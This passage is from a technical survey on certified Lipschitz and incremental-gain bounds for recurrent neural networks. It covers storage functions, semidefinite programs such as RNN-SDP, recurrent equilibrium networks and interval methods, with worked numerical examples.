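Let $V(\Delta h) = \Delta h^\top P\,\Delta h$, where $P$ is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. $V$ measures the squared distance between the states of two runs, and $P$, which the solver chooses, determines how much each direction counts. Control theorists call $V$ a storage function. The aim is to show that at every step

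$$V(\Delta h_t) - V(\Delta h_{t-1}) \le \gamma^2\|\Delta x_t\|^2 - \|\Delta y_t\|^2.$$

This is the incremental dissipation inequality. It works like an energy balance. A difference in the input supplies energy, a difference in the output uses it up, and the stored energy can grow by at most what is left.

Now add up the inequality over steps 1 to $T$. On the left, all the intermediate terms cancel:

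$$V(\Delta h_T) - V(\Delta h_0) \le \gamma^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\Delta x_t\|^2 - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\Delta y_t\|^2.$$

Since $V(\Delta h_T)$ is never negative, we can drop it and rearrange:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\Delta y_t\|^2 \le \gamma^2\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\Delta x_t\|^2 + V(\Delta h_0).$$

If both runs start from the same state, the last term is zero and $\gamma$ bounds the incremental gain. The one-step inequality does not involve $T$, so the bound holds for sequences of any length.

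The one-step inequality itself follows from the S-procedure, just as in LipSDP. Give each neuron a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and require that

$$V(\Delta h_t) - V(\Delta h_{t-1}) + \|\Delta y_t\|^2 - \gamma^2\|\Delta x_t\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta w_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta w_i) \le 0$$

for all $\Delta h_{t-1}$, $\Delta x_t$ and $\Delta w_t$. For the standard network, with $\Lambda = \mathrm{diag}(\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n)$, this means that the matrix

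$$\begin{pmatrix} -P & 0 & W_h^\top\Lambda \\ 0 & -\gamma^2 I & W_x^\top\Lambda \\ \Lambda W_h & \Lambda W_x & P + W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}} - 2\Lambda \end{pmatrix}$$

has no positive eigenvalue. When the weights are fixed, the matrix is linear in $P$, $\Lambda$ and $\gamma^2$, so finding the smallest $\gamma$ is a semidefinite program. With 10 neurons and 2 inputs the matrix has 22 rows. A program for the same network unrolled over 100 steps, with a row for every input and every state component, has 1,210.

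### The running example

Take $h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t)$ and $y_t = h_t$, so that $b = 0$. Write $a$ for the difference in the previous state, $d$ for the difference in the input and $c$ for the difference in the new state. The storage function is $V(a) = p\,a^2$ with a single weight $p$. Choose $p = 4$, $\lambda = 5$ and $\gamma = 2.5$. The left-hand side of the requirement is then

$$5c^2 - 4a^2 - 6.25\,d^2 + 10\,c\,(0.8a + 0.5d - c) = -5\,(c - 0.8a - 0.5d)^2 - 0.8\,(a - 2.5d)^2,$$

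which is never positive. The incremental gain is therefore at most 2.5, over any horizon.

The bound is exact. Both squares vanish when $a = c = 2.5d$, which describes two runs whose inputs have differed by the same amount for so long that the state difference has settled. The real network comes arbitrarily close to this case. Start two runs at $h_0 = 0$, one with all inputs zero and the other with all inputs equal to a small number $\varepsilon$. Near zero, tanh is almost the identity, so the output difference is about $0.5\varepsilon$, then $0.9\varepsilon$, then $1.22\varepsilon$, and rises towards $0.5\varepsilon/(1 - 0.8) = 2.5\varepsilon$. For long sequences and small $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the two norms approaches 2.5. (A non-zero bias changes nothing here, because an unrestricted input can cancel it.)

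Other storage weights give valid but larger bounds, such as 2.61 for $p = 3$ and 2.83 for $p = 8$. If $p$ is at most $16/9$, no finite $\gamma$ satisfies the inequality.

A gain of 2.5 is pessimistic for a single prediction. But the storage argument can also bound the pointwise constant if we leave out the output term and ask only that

$$V(\Delta h_t) \le V(\Delta h_{t-1}) + \|\Delta x_t\|^2.$$

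In the example, this holds with $p = \lambda = 1.44$, because the corresponding left-hand side is $-1.44(c - 0.8a - 0.5d)^2 - (0.72a - 0.8d)^2$. Adding up over time and dividing by 1.44 gives

$$\Delta y_T^2 \le \Delta h_0^2 + 0.694\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta x_t^2.$$

With equal initial states, the change in any single output is therefore at most $\sqrt{0.694} \approx 0.83$ times the size of the input disturbance. If $h_0$ counts as part of the input, the bound is 1. The true pointwise constant is 0.943 after one step and falls towards 0.83, so a bound for unlimited time loses little accuracy here, even with the initial state included.

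### When no storage function exists

With a recurrent weight of 1.1 instead of 0.8, no $p$ satisfies the dissipation inequality, which is correct because that network has no finite gain over unlimited time. But the method also fails for some networks that do have a finite gain, because the inequality has to hold for every combination of slopes between 0 and 1.

Suppose two neurons both receive the pre-activation $k(h_1 - h_2) + x$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are their previous outputs, and the network's output is $h_1$. After the first step the two states are always equal, so $k$ no longer matters and the output is $\tanh(x)$, which has a gain of 1. However, the slope limits allow the first neuron to have slope 1 and the second slope 0 at every step. The difference in $h_1$ would then grow by a factor of $k$ per step, so no valid storage function exists for $k \ge 1$. LipSDP on the unrolled network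 would still return a finite bound for each horizon, but for $k > 1$ that bound would grow exponentially with the number of steps.

How restrictive such conditions are depends on what they assume about the activations. Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*, compare matrix inequalities that guarantee contraction. Some assume only that an activation never magnifies a difference (slopes between −1 and 1), while others also assume that it never decreases (slopes between 0 and 1). They find that the set of admissible weights is largest for continuous-time networks with non-decreasing activations. For example, $\dot h = -h + \tanh(-5h)$ contracts despite its large weight because the feedback always pushes the state back towards zero. If slopes could be negative, the same feedback might push the state away from zero. In discrete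 time the weight is too large in either case, since $h_t = \tanh(-5h_{t-1})$ overshoots and oscillates.

### Building the bound into the network

Analysing a finished network may give a disappointing bound or none at all. *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* therefore restricts training to networks that satisfy the inequality. The difficulty is that the weights are now unknown too, and they appear multiplied by $P$ and $\Lambda$, so the problem is no longer convex. Even linear systems have this problem. The 2021 tutorial on contraction-based methods gives the example

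$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Both matrices describe stable systems, with a largest eigenvalue of 0.5. Their average has an eigenvalue of 1.25 and is unstable.

The solution is to write the model with more parameters than it needs. Instead of $h_t = a\,h_{t-1}$, write $e\,h_t = f\,h_{t-1}$, so that $a = f/e$. The stability condition becomes

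$$\begin{pmatrix} 2e - p & -f \\ -f & p \end{pmatrix} \succ 0,$$

where $\succ 0$ means that all eigenvalues are positive. This is linear in $e$, $f$ and $p$, and therefore convex. It excludes no stable model, because with $p = e$ it reduces to $|f| < e$. For the activations, one multiplies each neuron's equation by its $\lambda_i$, learns the products and divides by $\lambda_i$ afterwards to recover the weights.

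The 2020 method used an interior-point algorithm to train networks under this matrix inequality, in tests on simulated masses and springs with 10-state models. Revay and colleagues later wrote that such constraints limit training to relatively small networks. The same group had already avoided them for networks without memory. In *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020) note that enforcing a matrix inequality becomes a major bottleneck even with 100 activations or fewer, so they construct the weights so that the inequality always holds.

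Recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and in a journal in 2024, extend this idea to networks with memory. The scalar model above is enough to show how it works. Take any $2 \times 2$ matrix $X$ and form $H = X^\top X + \epsilon I$ with a small $\epsilon > 0$, which always has positive eigenvalues. Then set $p = H_{22}$, $f = -H_{12}$ and $e = \tfrac12(H_{11} + H_{22})$. For

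$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and negligible $\epsilon$, this gives $e = 3$, $f = -2$ and $a = -2/3$. Every choice of $X$ gives a stable model, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust $X$ freely. To enforce a chosen gain $\gamma$, the construction adds a further term to $H$ that depends on $\gamma$ and on the input and output weights. Every network along the way satisfies the bound, so training can stop at any time.

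RENs also allow $D_{11}$ to be non-zero, which lets neurons feed one another within a single time step. The activations' outputs are then generally the solution of an equation, which is why the name includes "equilibrium". In acyclic RENs, each neuron depends only on earlier ones, so a computer can evaluate them in order without solving an equation. A REN with $D_{11} = 0$ is a network of the 2020 type.

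The construction gives no bound for a network already trained in the ordinary way. Bounding such a network requires either solving the semidefinite program with the weights fixed, which may find no bound, or retraining the network.

### What a smaller gain costs in accuracy

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on measurements from an F-16 fighter jet. A shaker mounted on a wing made the aircraft vibrate, and the models predicted the readings of three accelerometers. Each model had about 118,000 parameters, and the RENs had 75 states and 150 neurons. The error below is the norm of the prediction error divided by the norm of the measured output. The observed gain is the largest that a gradient search found, so it is a lower bound on the true gain. The figures are for acyclic RENs.

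| Prescribed bound on the gain | Observed gain | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None (contraction only) | 91.0 | 16.2% |

A bound of 40 cuts the observed gain by 60% compared with the network that only has to contract, but adds just four percentage points of error, approximately. Lowering the bound from 40 to 10 adds another ten. For bounds up to 40, the prescribed value is at most 14% above the observed gain, so it can't be very loose. At 100 it is 65% above, but the inequality isn't necessarily loose, because the bound is set before training and the network may fit the data best with a lower gain. Running the semidefinite program on the trained network could then give a smaller certified bound.

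Ordinary networks were far more sensitive than RENs. Revay and colleagues attacked four of the F-16 models with input disturbances of norm below 0.05. The standard recurrent network had a gain of 980 and the LSTM (long short-term memory, a widely used type with gates) had a gain of 290, while the two RENs had gains of 37 and 8.6. In a second benchmark, the models had to predict the output voltage of an electronic circuit, known as a Wiener–Hammerstein system, from two measured input voltages. The RENs typically had about 1% of the standard network's sensitivity on this task.

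At a high gain, RENs were also slightly more accurate than the LSTM. They had similar gain bounds to the 2020 networks but fitted the data better. With no prescribed gain, the acyclic REN had an error of 16%, compared with 24% for the 2020 networks.

### Two runs that start from different states

This framework's guarantee includes the term $d$ for different initial states, although Hamelbeck and Schiffer criticise the framework for leaving out initialisation. In the proof by Revay and colleagues, $d$ is the initial value of the storage function, $V(\Delta h_0)$. The 2020 paper has the same term, multiplied by $\gamma$ because it scales the inequality differently. Only the 2021 tutorial assumes identical initial states when deriving the gain bound, so the term drops out there.

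The matrix $P$ is known once the program is solved or the REN is trained, so anyone can turn the extra term into a number. In the scaling used above, if $p_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $P$, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\Delta y_t\|^2 \le \max(\gamma^2, p_{\max})\Big(\|\Delta h_0\|^2 + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\Delta x_t\|^2\Big).$$

In the running example the maximum is $\max(6.25,\ 4) = 6.25$, so the gain of 2.5 also covers errors in the initial state. The weight of 4 on the initial state is larger than necessary, because when the inputs are identical, the squared output differences sum to at most $0.64/0.36 \approx 1.78$ times the squared initial difference. The solver sets $p$ to make $\gamma$ small, and nothing in the program favours a tight bound on the effect of the initial state.

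The experiments further support the criticism. The gradient search for the largest gain always starts both runs from the same state, so none of the observed gains in the table includes an initialisation error. Revay and colleagues did test a wrong initial state elsewhere in the paper, where a REN estimates the state of a simulated chemical reaction at 51 points from one measurement in the middle. The estimate began at 0 while the true state was 1 everywhere, and the error quickly decayed to zero. This supports the claim that the effect of the network's initial state fades, but if a controller restarts its model every few steps, its designer also needs to know how large the error is before it fades. Hamelbeck and Schiffer are right that the published gain figures don't provide this.

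### Enclosing the gradient with intervals

Guo, Li and Farjudian (2023), in *Validated Computation of Lipschitz Constant of Recurrent Neural Networks*, use guaranteed bounds on the network's gradient instead of storage functions or semidefinite programs. On a box of inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest norm that the gradient reaches. Their method computes intervals that must contain the gradient, then searches for the maximum norm by repeatedly bisecting the box. ReLU has no gradient at zero, so they use Clarke's generalised gradient, which at that point is the whole interval of slopes from 0 to 1.

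In one step of the running example, with $h_0$ and $x_1$ both between −1 and 1, the pre-activation $0.8\,h_0 + 0.5\,x_1$ lies between −1.3 and 1.3, where tanh has slopes between 0.26 and 1. The gradient is this slope times the vector $(0.8,\ 0.5)$, so its norm is at most 0.943. On the smaller box where both variables lie between 0.5 and 1, the pre-activation is at least 0.65, so the slope is at most 0.67 and the norm is at most 0.64. The norm at the origin is 0.943, so the maximum can't be in the smaller box and the search can ignore that box. The search gives a certified bound and also locates the region of the input domain where the network is least robust.

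This calculation uses the actual pre-activations, including the biases, unlike a program built only from weights and slope limits. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, developed a version for feedforward networks that uses arbitrary-precision interval arithmetic, so floating-point errors cannot invalidate the result. They proved that the algorithm is complete for differentiable networks and for ReLU networks in general position.

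The method is difficult to use in high dimensions. A network with two inputs has 20 input coordinates after ten steps, and halving the range of each once produces about a million boxes. Guo and colleagues report experiments on standard recurrent networks. Hamelbeck and Schiffer consider the method especially valuable for short sequences with few dimensions, and they point out that it assumes a fixed initial state. The initial state $h_0$ can be allowed to vary by adding its coordinates to the box, as in the example, but each added coordinate adds to the computation the search requires. The method also gives no bound for unlimited time.

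### Gated and state-space networks

LSTMs and gated recurrent units (GRUs) multiply signals together, and the slope inequality for a single activation does not cover a product. An LSTM updates its cell, the part of its memory that lasts longest, by

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component, the gates $f_t$ and $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1, and $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1. Between two runs, marked without and with a prime, one component of the first product changes by

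$$f c - f' c' = f\,(c - c') + c'\,(f - f').$$

A change in the gate is multiplied by the cell's value. If the input is unrestricted, it can hold $f_t$ and $i_t$ close to 1, and the cell can grow by almost 1 at every step, so the factor $c'$ has no limit that holds for all time. A known input range provides one. For example, if it keeps the pre-activation of the forget gate $f_t$ below 3, the gate stays below 0.953 and a cell that starts at zero never exceeds $1/(1 - 0.953) \approx 21$. This kind of argument may therefore need an input constraint to give any bound here, whereas in a tanh network the constraint can only tighten an existing bound.

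A GRU is easier in this respect. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in this range stays there whatever the input. For both architectures, Hamelbeck and Schiffer cite conditions for incremental input-to-state stability, meaning that two runs stay close if their inputs do and the effect of different initial states fades. These conditions establish stability but don't by themselves give a small numerical bound on the gain.

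In a state-space layer, the recurrence $h_t = A h_{t-1} + B x_t$ is linear, and the activations come after it, outside the loop. For the recurrence alone, the dissipation inequality needs no multipliers and gives the exact gain whenever the recurrence is stable. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) includes such layers in a semidefinite bound for the whole network. It treats the network as a dynamical system in which layer $k$ corresponds to time step $k$, and exploits this structure with a recursion over the layers. Selective state-space layers, such as those in the Mamba architecture, let the input change $A$ and $B$ at each step, which brings back the products that make gated networks difficult to bound.

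*Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) combines a linear component with a Lipschitz nonlinearity and derives conditions for global stability. The word "Lipschitz" in the title refers to that nonlinearity. Here too, a stable network can still have a large gain, measured as the Lipschitz constant from its inputs to its outputs.

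## 2025: one semidefinite program for the unrolled recurrent network

Hamelbeck and Schiffer's RNN-SDP fixes a horizon $N$, unrolls the network and bounds the pointwise constant at step $N$. It addresses single predictions made a few steps after a restart, for which a bound on the gain over unlimited time is a poor guide. Hamelbeck and Schiffer were responding to Bonassi and colleagues, who had pointed out in 2022 that control engineers had nothing like LipSDP for recurrent networks. RNN-SDP constrains the activations with the same slope inequalities as LipSDP. The derivation differs mainly in bookkeeping, because a new input arrives at every layer and $h_0$ also counts as an input.

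### Stacking the network into one vector

Suppose the network has $m$ inputs per step and $n$ neurons. Put all the inputs and all the hidden states into one vector,

$$z = (x_1, \dots, x_N,\ h_0, h_1, \dots, h_N),$$

which has $mN + n(N+1)$ entries. Two matrices extract what the Lipschitz condition needs. $E_{\text{in}}$ selects everything that counts as an input, and $E_{\text{out}}$ computes the output without its bias:

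$$E_{\text{in}}\,z = (x_1, \dots, x_N, h_0), \qquad E_{\text{out}}\,z = W_{\text{out}} h_N.$$

Run the network twice and let $\Delta z$ be the difference between the two stacked vectors. With $\rho = L^2$, the Lipschitz condition becomes

$$\Delta z^\top M\,\Delta z \le 0, \qquad M = E_{\text{out}}^\top E_{\text{out}} - \rho\,E_{\text{in}}^\top E_{\text{in}}.$$

$M$ is block diagonal, with $-\rho I$ in the blocks for the inputs and $h_0$, zeros in the blocks for $h_1$ to $h_{N-1}$, and $W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}}$ in the block for $h_N$. As in LipSDP, no $\rho$ would work if $\Delta z$ could be any vector, so the proof has to use the fact that the inputs and $h_0$ determine the later states.

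The $N$ update equations fit into a single one,

$$B z = \varphi(A z + \tilde b),$$

where the $t$-th block of rows in $A$ computes $W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1}$, the $t$-th block in $B$ selects $h_t$, and $\tilde b$ repeats the bias $N$ times. Between two runs the biases cancel, so $A\,\Delta z$ contains all the differences in pre-activations and $B\,\Delta z$ all the differences in activation outputs. Now give every neuron at every time step its own multiplier, and collect these in a diagonal matrix $T$ with $nN$ non-negative entries. The weighted sum of the slope inequalities is

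$$\Delta z^\top Q\,\Delta z \ge 0, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta\,T & (\alpha+\beta)\,T \\ (\alpha+\beta)\,T & -2T \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}.$$

For tanh and ReLU, whose slopes lie in $[0, 1]$, this simplifies to $Q = A^\top T B + B^\top T A - 2B^\top T B$.

If $M + Q$ has no positive eigenvalue, then for any two runs

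$$\Delta z^\top M\,\Delta z \le -\Delta z^\top Q\,\Delta z \le 0,$$

which is the Lipschitz condition. RNN-SDP therefore solves

$$\min_{\rho,\,T}\ \rho \quad \text{subject to} \quad M + Q \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that no eigenvalue is positive. The matrix is linear in $\rho$ and $T$, so this is a semidefinite program, and $\sqrt\rho$ is a certified bound.

The paper's formula for $Q$ puts $A$ and $B$ side by side, but the dimensions only match if one is stacked on top of the other. The paper also defines $T$ as an $n \times n$ matrix, which is too small for $N$ steps. Repeating the same $n$ multipliers at every step would give a valid but larger bound.

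### Two steps written out

For $N = 2$ the stacked vector is $(x_1, x_2, h_0, h_1, h_2)$. With slopes in $[0, 1]$ and $T = \mathrm{diag}(T_1, T_2)$, the condition is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & 0 & 0 & W_x^\top T_1 & 0 \\ 0 & -\rho I & 0 & 0 & W_x^\top T_2 \\ 0 & 0 & -\rho I & W_h^\top T_1 & 0 \\ T_1 W_x & 0 & T_1 W_h & -2T_1 & W_h^\top T_2 \\ 0 & T_2 W_x & 0 & T_2 W_h & W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}} - 2T_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0.$$

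The fourth row, for $h_1$, has entries in the columns for $x_1$ and $h_0$, which produce $h_1$, and in the column for $h_2$, which depends on $h_1$. The biases do not appear in the matrix, so a known input range can affect the matrix only through the slope limits $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

In the running example, $h_t = \tanh(0.8\,h_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_t)$ with $y_t = h_t$, every block is a single number. Write $a$ for the difference in $h_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ for the differences in the inputs, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ for those in $h_1$ and $h_2$. Choose $\rho = 0.8196$ and multipliers $0.921$ and $1$. The quadratic form of $M + Q$ is then, with rounded coefficients,

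$$-(c_2 - 0.8c_1 - 0.5d_2)^2 - 0.921\,(c_1 - 0.8a - 0.5d_1)^2 - 0.570\,(d_2 - 0.702\,c_1)^2 - 0.921\,(0.8d_1 - 0.5a)^2.$$

A sum of negative squares is never positive, so the bound is $\sqrt{0.8196} \approx 0.905$. (With a single multiplier for both steps, the best bound would be 0.907.)

All four squares vanish when $(a, d_1, d_2)$ is proportional to $(0.64,\ 0.4,\ 0.5)$, which is the worst disturbance. Its largest component is in the initial state, even though the effect of $h_0$ passes through two activations before it reaches the output.

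### The running example at every horizon

We can find the multipliers for any $N$ by hand. Assign to the squared difference in each state $h_t$ a weight $p_t$, and use the same number as the multiplier for step $t$. With $v_t = 0.8\,c_{t-1} + 0.5\,d_t$ as the difference in the pre-activation,

$$p_t c_t^2 + 2p_t c_t(v_t - c_t) = p_t v_t^2 - p_t(c_t - v_t)^2 \le p_t v_t^2.$$

It then remains to ensure that

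$$p_t\,(0.8\,c_{t-1} + 0.5\,d_t)^2 \le p_{t-1}\,c_{t-1}^2 + \rho\,d_t^2$$

at every step. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this holds for all $c_{t-1}$ and $d_t$ exactly when $0.64/p_{t-1} + 0.25/\rho \le 1/p_t$. The ratio $r_t = \rho/p_t$ turns the condition, taken with equality, into a simple recursion:

$$r_t = 0.64\,r_{t-1} + 0.25.$$

The initial state carries the weight $\rho$, so $r_0 = 1$. The output carries the weight 1, so $\rho = r_N$. Written out,

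$$L_N^2 = 0.8^{2N} + 0.25\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} 0.64^k.$$

No smaller bound is possible. For inputs and initial states near zero, tanh is almost the identity, and the network is almost the linear function

$$y_N \approx 0.8^N h_0 + 0.5\sum_{t=1}^{N} 0.8^{N-t}\,x_t.$$

The Lipschitz constant of a linear function with one output is the norm of its coefficients, and the squared norm here equals the formula above. The program is therefore exact at every horizon. The same argument works for any single neuron whose activation reaches slope 1, with $w_h^2$ in place of 0.64, $\|w_x\|^2$ in place of 0.25, and the result multiplied by $w_{\text{out}}^2$. As before, a bias makes no difference while the inputs are unrestricted.

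| Horizon $N$ | Share of $L_N^2$ from $h_0$ | Share from the inputs | $L_N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.250 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.410 | 0.410 | 0.905 |
| 3 | 0.262 | 0.512 | 0.880 |
| 5 | 0.107 | 0.620 | 0.853 |
| 10 | 0.012 | 0.686 | 0.835 |
| ∞ | 0 | 0.694 | 0.833 |

The initial state $h_0$ accounts for 72% of the squared constant after one step and less than 2% after ten. With $h_0$ included, the constant falls from 0.943 at $N = 1$ to a limit of 0.833, whereas it would rise from 0.5 to the same limit if both runs had to start from the same state. A controller that restarts its model every few steps operates in the upper rows of the table, where a constant that ignores $h_0$ would be far too small.

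### A baseline without a solver

The same recursion works for networks of any size if we replace the weights with spectral norms. Suppose that after $t-1$ steps the state difference is at most $g_{t-1}$ times the norm of all disturbances so far. The next update multiplies the state difference by at most $\|W_h\|$ and adds at most $\|W_x\|$ times the new input difference, so by Cauchy–Schwarz $g_t^2 = \|W_h\|^2 g_{t-1}^2 + \|W_x\|^2$, with $g_0 = 1$. Hence

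$$L_N^2 \le \|W_{\text{out}}\|^2\Big(\|W_x\|^2\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\|W_h\|^{2k} + \|W_h\|^{2N}\Big).$$

This norm recursion takes almost no computation, so a semidefinite program is only worth solving if it gives a clearly tighter bound. Its bound is never looser, because giving all the neurons in a time step the same multiplier, computed as in the running example, satisfies $M + Q \preceq 0$ with the $\rho$ from the recursion. (*Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* contains the analogous argument for the norm product in feedforward networks.) For one neuron with one input, the two bounds are equal.

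Hamelbeck and Schiffer compare RNN-SDP only with empirical lower bounds, so their results don't show how close the norm recursion would have come to the same accuracy. Comparing the two methods would be informative because they train their networks until $\|W_h\| < 1$. The norm recursion then stays finite at every horizon and tends to $\|W_{\text{out}}\|\,\|W_x\|/\sqrt{1 - \|W_h\|^2}$ as the horizon grows.

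Even under this condition, the two bounds can differ considerably. For example, suppose two neurons do not interact and have recurrent weights 0.9 and 0.1. Each has its own input with weight 1, and the output is the state of the second neuron. The norm recursion uses the larger recurrent weight and gives a bound of 1.35 at $N = 1$, rising to 2.29 for long sequences. The semidefinite program sets the multipliers of the first neuron to zero, since that neuron does not affect the output, and gives the exact Lipschitz constant, which is 1.005 to three decimals at every horizon.

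Without the condition on $\|W_h\|$, the two bounds can differ greatly. Suppose the second neuron computes $\tanh(x_t)$, the first computes tanh of 10 times the second's previous state, and the output is the first neuron's state. From the second step onwards, the true Lipschitz constant is 10, and the program returns 10. The norm recursion multiplies its bound by 10 at every step, giving 100.5 at $N = 2$ and 1,005 at $N = 3$.

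However, with more than one neuron the program is no longer exact in general. In the network from the previous section where both neurons receive $k(h_1 - h_2) + x$ and the output is $h_1$, the two states agree after one step, so for $N = 2$ the true constant is 1. The slope inequalities still allow the first neuron to have slope 1 and the second slope 0. For $k = 2$ the output difference could then be

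$$4a_1 - 4a_2 + 2d_1 + d_2,$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the differences in the two initial states. The norm of these coefficients is $\sqrt{37} \approx 6.1$, so RNN-SDP cannot certify less than 6.1. The norm recursion gives 17.0.

### Repeating the program for each horizon

The program for horizon $N$ bounds only the last output. To cover every prediction up to step $N$, Hamelbeck and Schiffer solve it once for each length from 1 to $N$ and take the largest result.

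In the running example, the maximum is 0.943, at the first step. But with an input weight of 1 instead of 0.5, the recursion becomes $r_t = 0.64\,r_{t-1} + 1$, and the constant rises from 1.28 at $N = 1$ towards 1.67. In general, the overall size of the weights does not show which horizon is worst, so a designer who needs a guarantee for the whole sequence has to check every horizon.

One could instead bound the whole output sequence with a single program. This only requires changing $E_{\text{out}}$ to return $W_{\text{out}} h_t$ for every $t$ from 1 to $N$, which puts $W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}}$ into the block of each of these states. Hamelbeck and Schiffer reject this option in their appendix because of the example in which the ratio is 1.25 for the first output alone and 1 for the whole sequence.

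That example concerns a single disturbance. Over all disturbances the order reverses, because we can make the inputs after step $t$ identical in both runs without changing the output at that step. Each output difference is also at most the pointwise constant $L_t$ times the norm of all disturbances, so

$$\max_t L_t \ \le\ L_{\text{seq}} \ \le\ \sqrt{L_1^2 + \dots + L_N^2}.$$

For example, a tanh network approximates the recurrence $h_t = -0.75\,h_{t-1} + 1.25\,x_t$ for small signals, with $y_t = h_t$ and a fixed initial state. In this recurrence, input differences of 4 and 3 change the first output by $1.25 \times 4 = 5$ and the second by $-0.75 \times 5 + 1.25 \times 3 = 0$, as in the appendix. The pointwise constants are 1.25 at the first step and 1.5625 at the second, while the sequence constant is about 1.80.

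The warning does apply to sampling. Perturbing every input at random rarely produces a disturbance that stops after the first step, so the dilution lowers the estimate of the sequence ratio. A certified bound does not have this problem because it covers all disturbances.

In the running example, the sequence constant is a loose bound for a single prediction. At $N = 2$ it is 1.25, while the pointwise constants are 0.943 and 0.905. As the horizon grows, it tends to the incremental gain of 2.5, while the pointwise constant tends to 0.833. Solving one program instead of $N$ would therefore give a valid bound for every prediction, but for late predictions that bound would be up to three times too large.

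### How large the program becomes

The matrix $M + Q$ has $mN + n(N+1)$ rows. The tank model in the paper has three inputs, but Hamelbeck and Schiffer state neither the number of hidden neurons nor the solving times. With 32 neurons and a horizon of 100 steps, the matrix would have

$$3 \times 100 + 32 \times 101 = 3{,}532$$

rows, and the solver would have to choose 3,200 multipliers and $\rho$.

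If solving time grows nearly cubically, as it did in the 2019 LipSDP experiments, solving the program for all 100 horizons takes about 26 times as long as solving it for the last one alone. If the last one takes 735 seconds, the time LipSDP needed for 3,000 neurons, the total is more than five hours for a single network. This estimate ignores differences in structure, hardware and solvers, and could easily be off by a large factor.

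Most of the matrix's entries are zero, however, because each state is linked only to the input at its own step and to the states directly before and after it. In the example with 3,532 rows, less than 2% of the entries can be nonzero when the slopes lie in $[0, 1]$. A solver that treats the matrix as dense therefore wastes most of its computation.

### Splitting the matrix along the chain

Xue and colleagues exploited this structure in feedforward networks. They draw a graph with one vertex for each row of the matrix and an edge wherever an entry may be non-zero. A graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has an edge between two vertices that are not neighbours in the cycle. By a known theorem, a matrix with a chordal graph has no positive eigenvalue if and only if it is a sum of smaller matrices with no positive eigenvalue, each confined to a group of vertices that are all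 linked to one another. With diagonal multipliers, each group in LipSDP consists of two neighbouring layers.

In an unrolled recurrent network, a group consists of $x_t$, $h_{t-1}$ and $h_t$. The single condition $M + Q \preceq 0$ then becomes $N$ conditions of the form

$$\begin{pmatrix} -P_{t-1} & 0 & W_h^\top T_t \\ 0 & -\rho I & W_x^\top T_t \\ T_t W_h & T_t W_x & P_t - 2T_t \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0, \qquad P_0 = \rho I, \quad P_N = W_{\text{out}}^\top W_{\text{out}}.$$

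The matrices $P_1, \dots, P_{N-1}$ are new unknowns. Each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel when we add the small matrices, which sum to $M + Q$. With 32 neurons and three inputs, each small matrix has $3 + 2 \times 32 = 67$ rows instead of 3,532.

The small conditions also have a direct interpretation. For two runs of the network, each one implies

$$\Delta h_t^\top P_t\,\Delta h_t \le \Delta h_{t-1}^\top P_{t-1}\,\Delta h_{t-1} + \rho\,\|\Delta x_t\|^2.$$

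Adding these inequalities over all steps gives $\|\Delta y_N\|^2 \le \rho\,(\|\Delta h_0\|^2 + \sum_t \|\Delta x_t\|^2)$. Control theorists use the same storage argument for unlimited time, except that here the storage function may change from step to step. RNN-SDP is therefore more closely related to the earlier gain bounds than their derivations suggest.

In the running example, letting $P_t$ vary with $t$ improves the bound to 0.905 at $N = 2$. The scalar $P_t$ takes the values 0.820, 0.921 and 1, which are the weights $p_t$ from the hand calculation. A constant $P$ could not give a bound below 1, because it would have to be at least 1 to cover the output and at most $\rho$ to cover the initial state. However, with a constant $P$, one small condition covers every horizon, including those longer than 100 steps, while the varying $P_t$ gives a bound only for $N = 2$.

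In their 2024 work on general architectures, Pauli and colleagues use dynamic programming to derive the same kind of layer-by-layer condition. They start from the squared output difference at the last layer and work backwards. At each layer they look for a function of the two runs' signals that is at least as large as the next layer's function. The exact functions would give the true Lipschitz constant but are impossible to compute in general, so Pauli and colleagues use only quadratic ones. They prove that splitting the LipSDP condition for fully connected networks in this way loses no accuracy, as Xue and colleagues also found.

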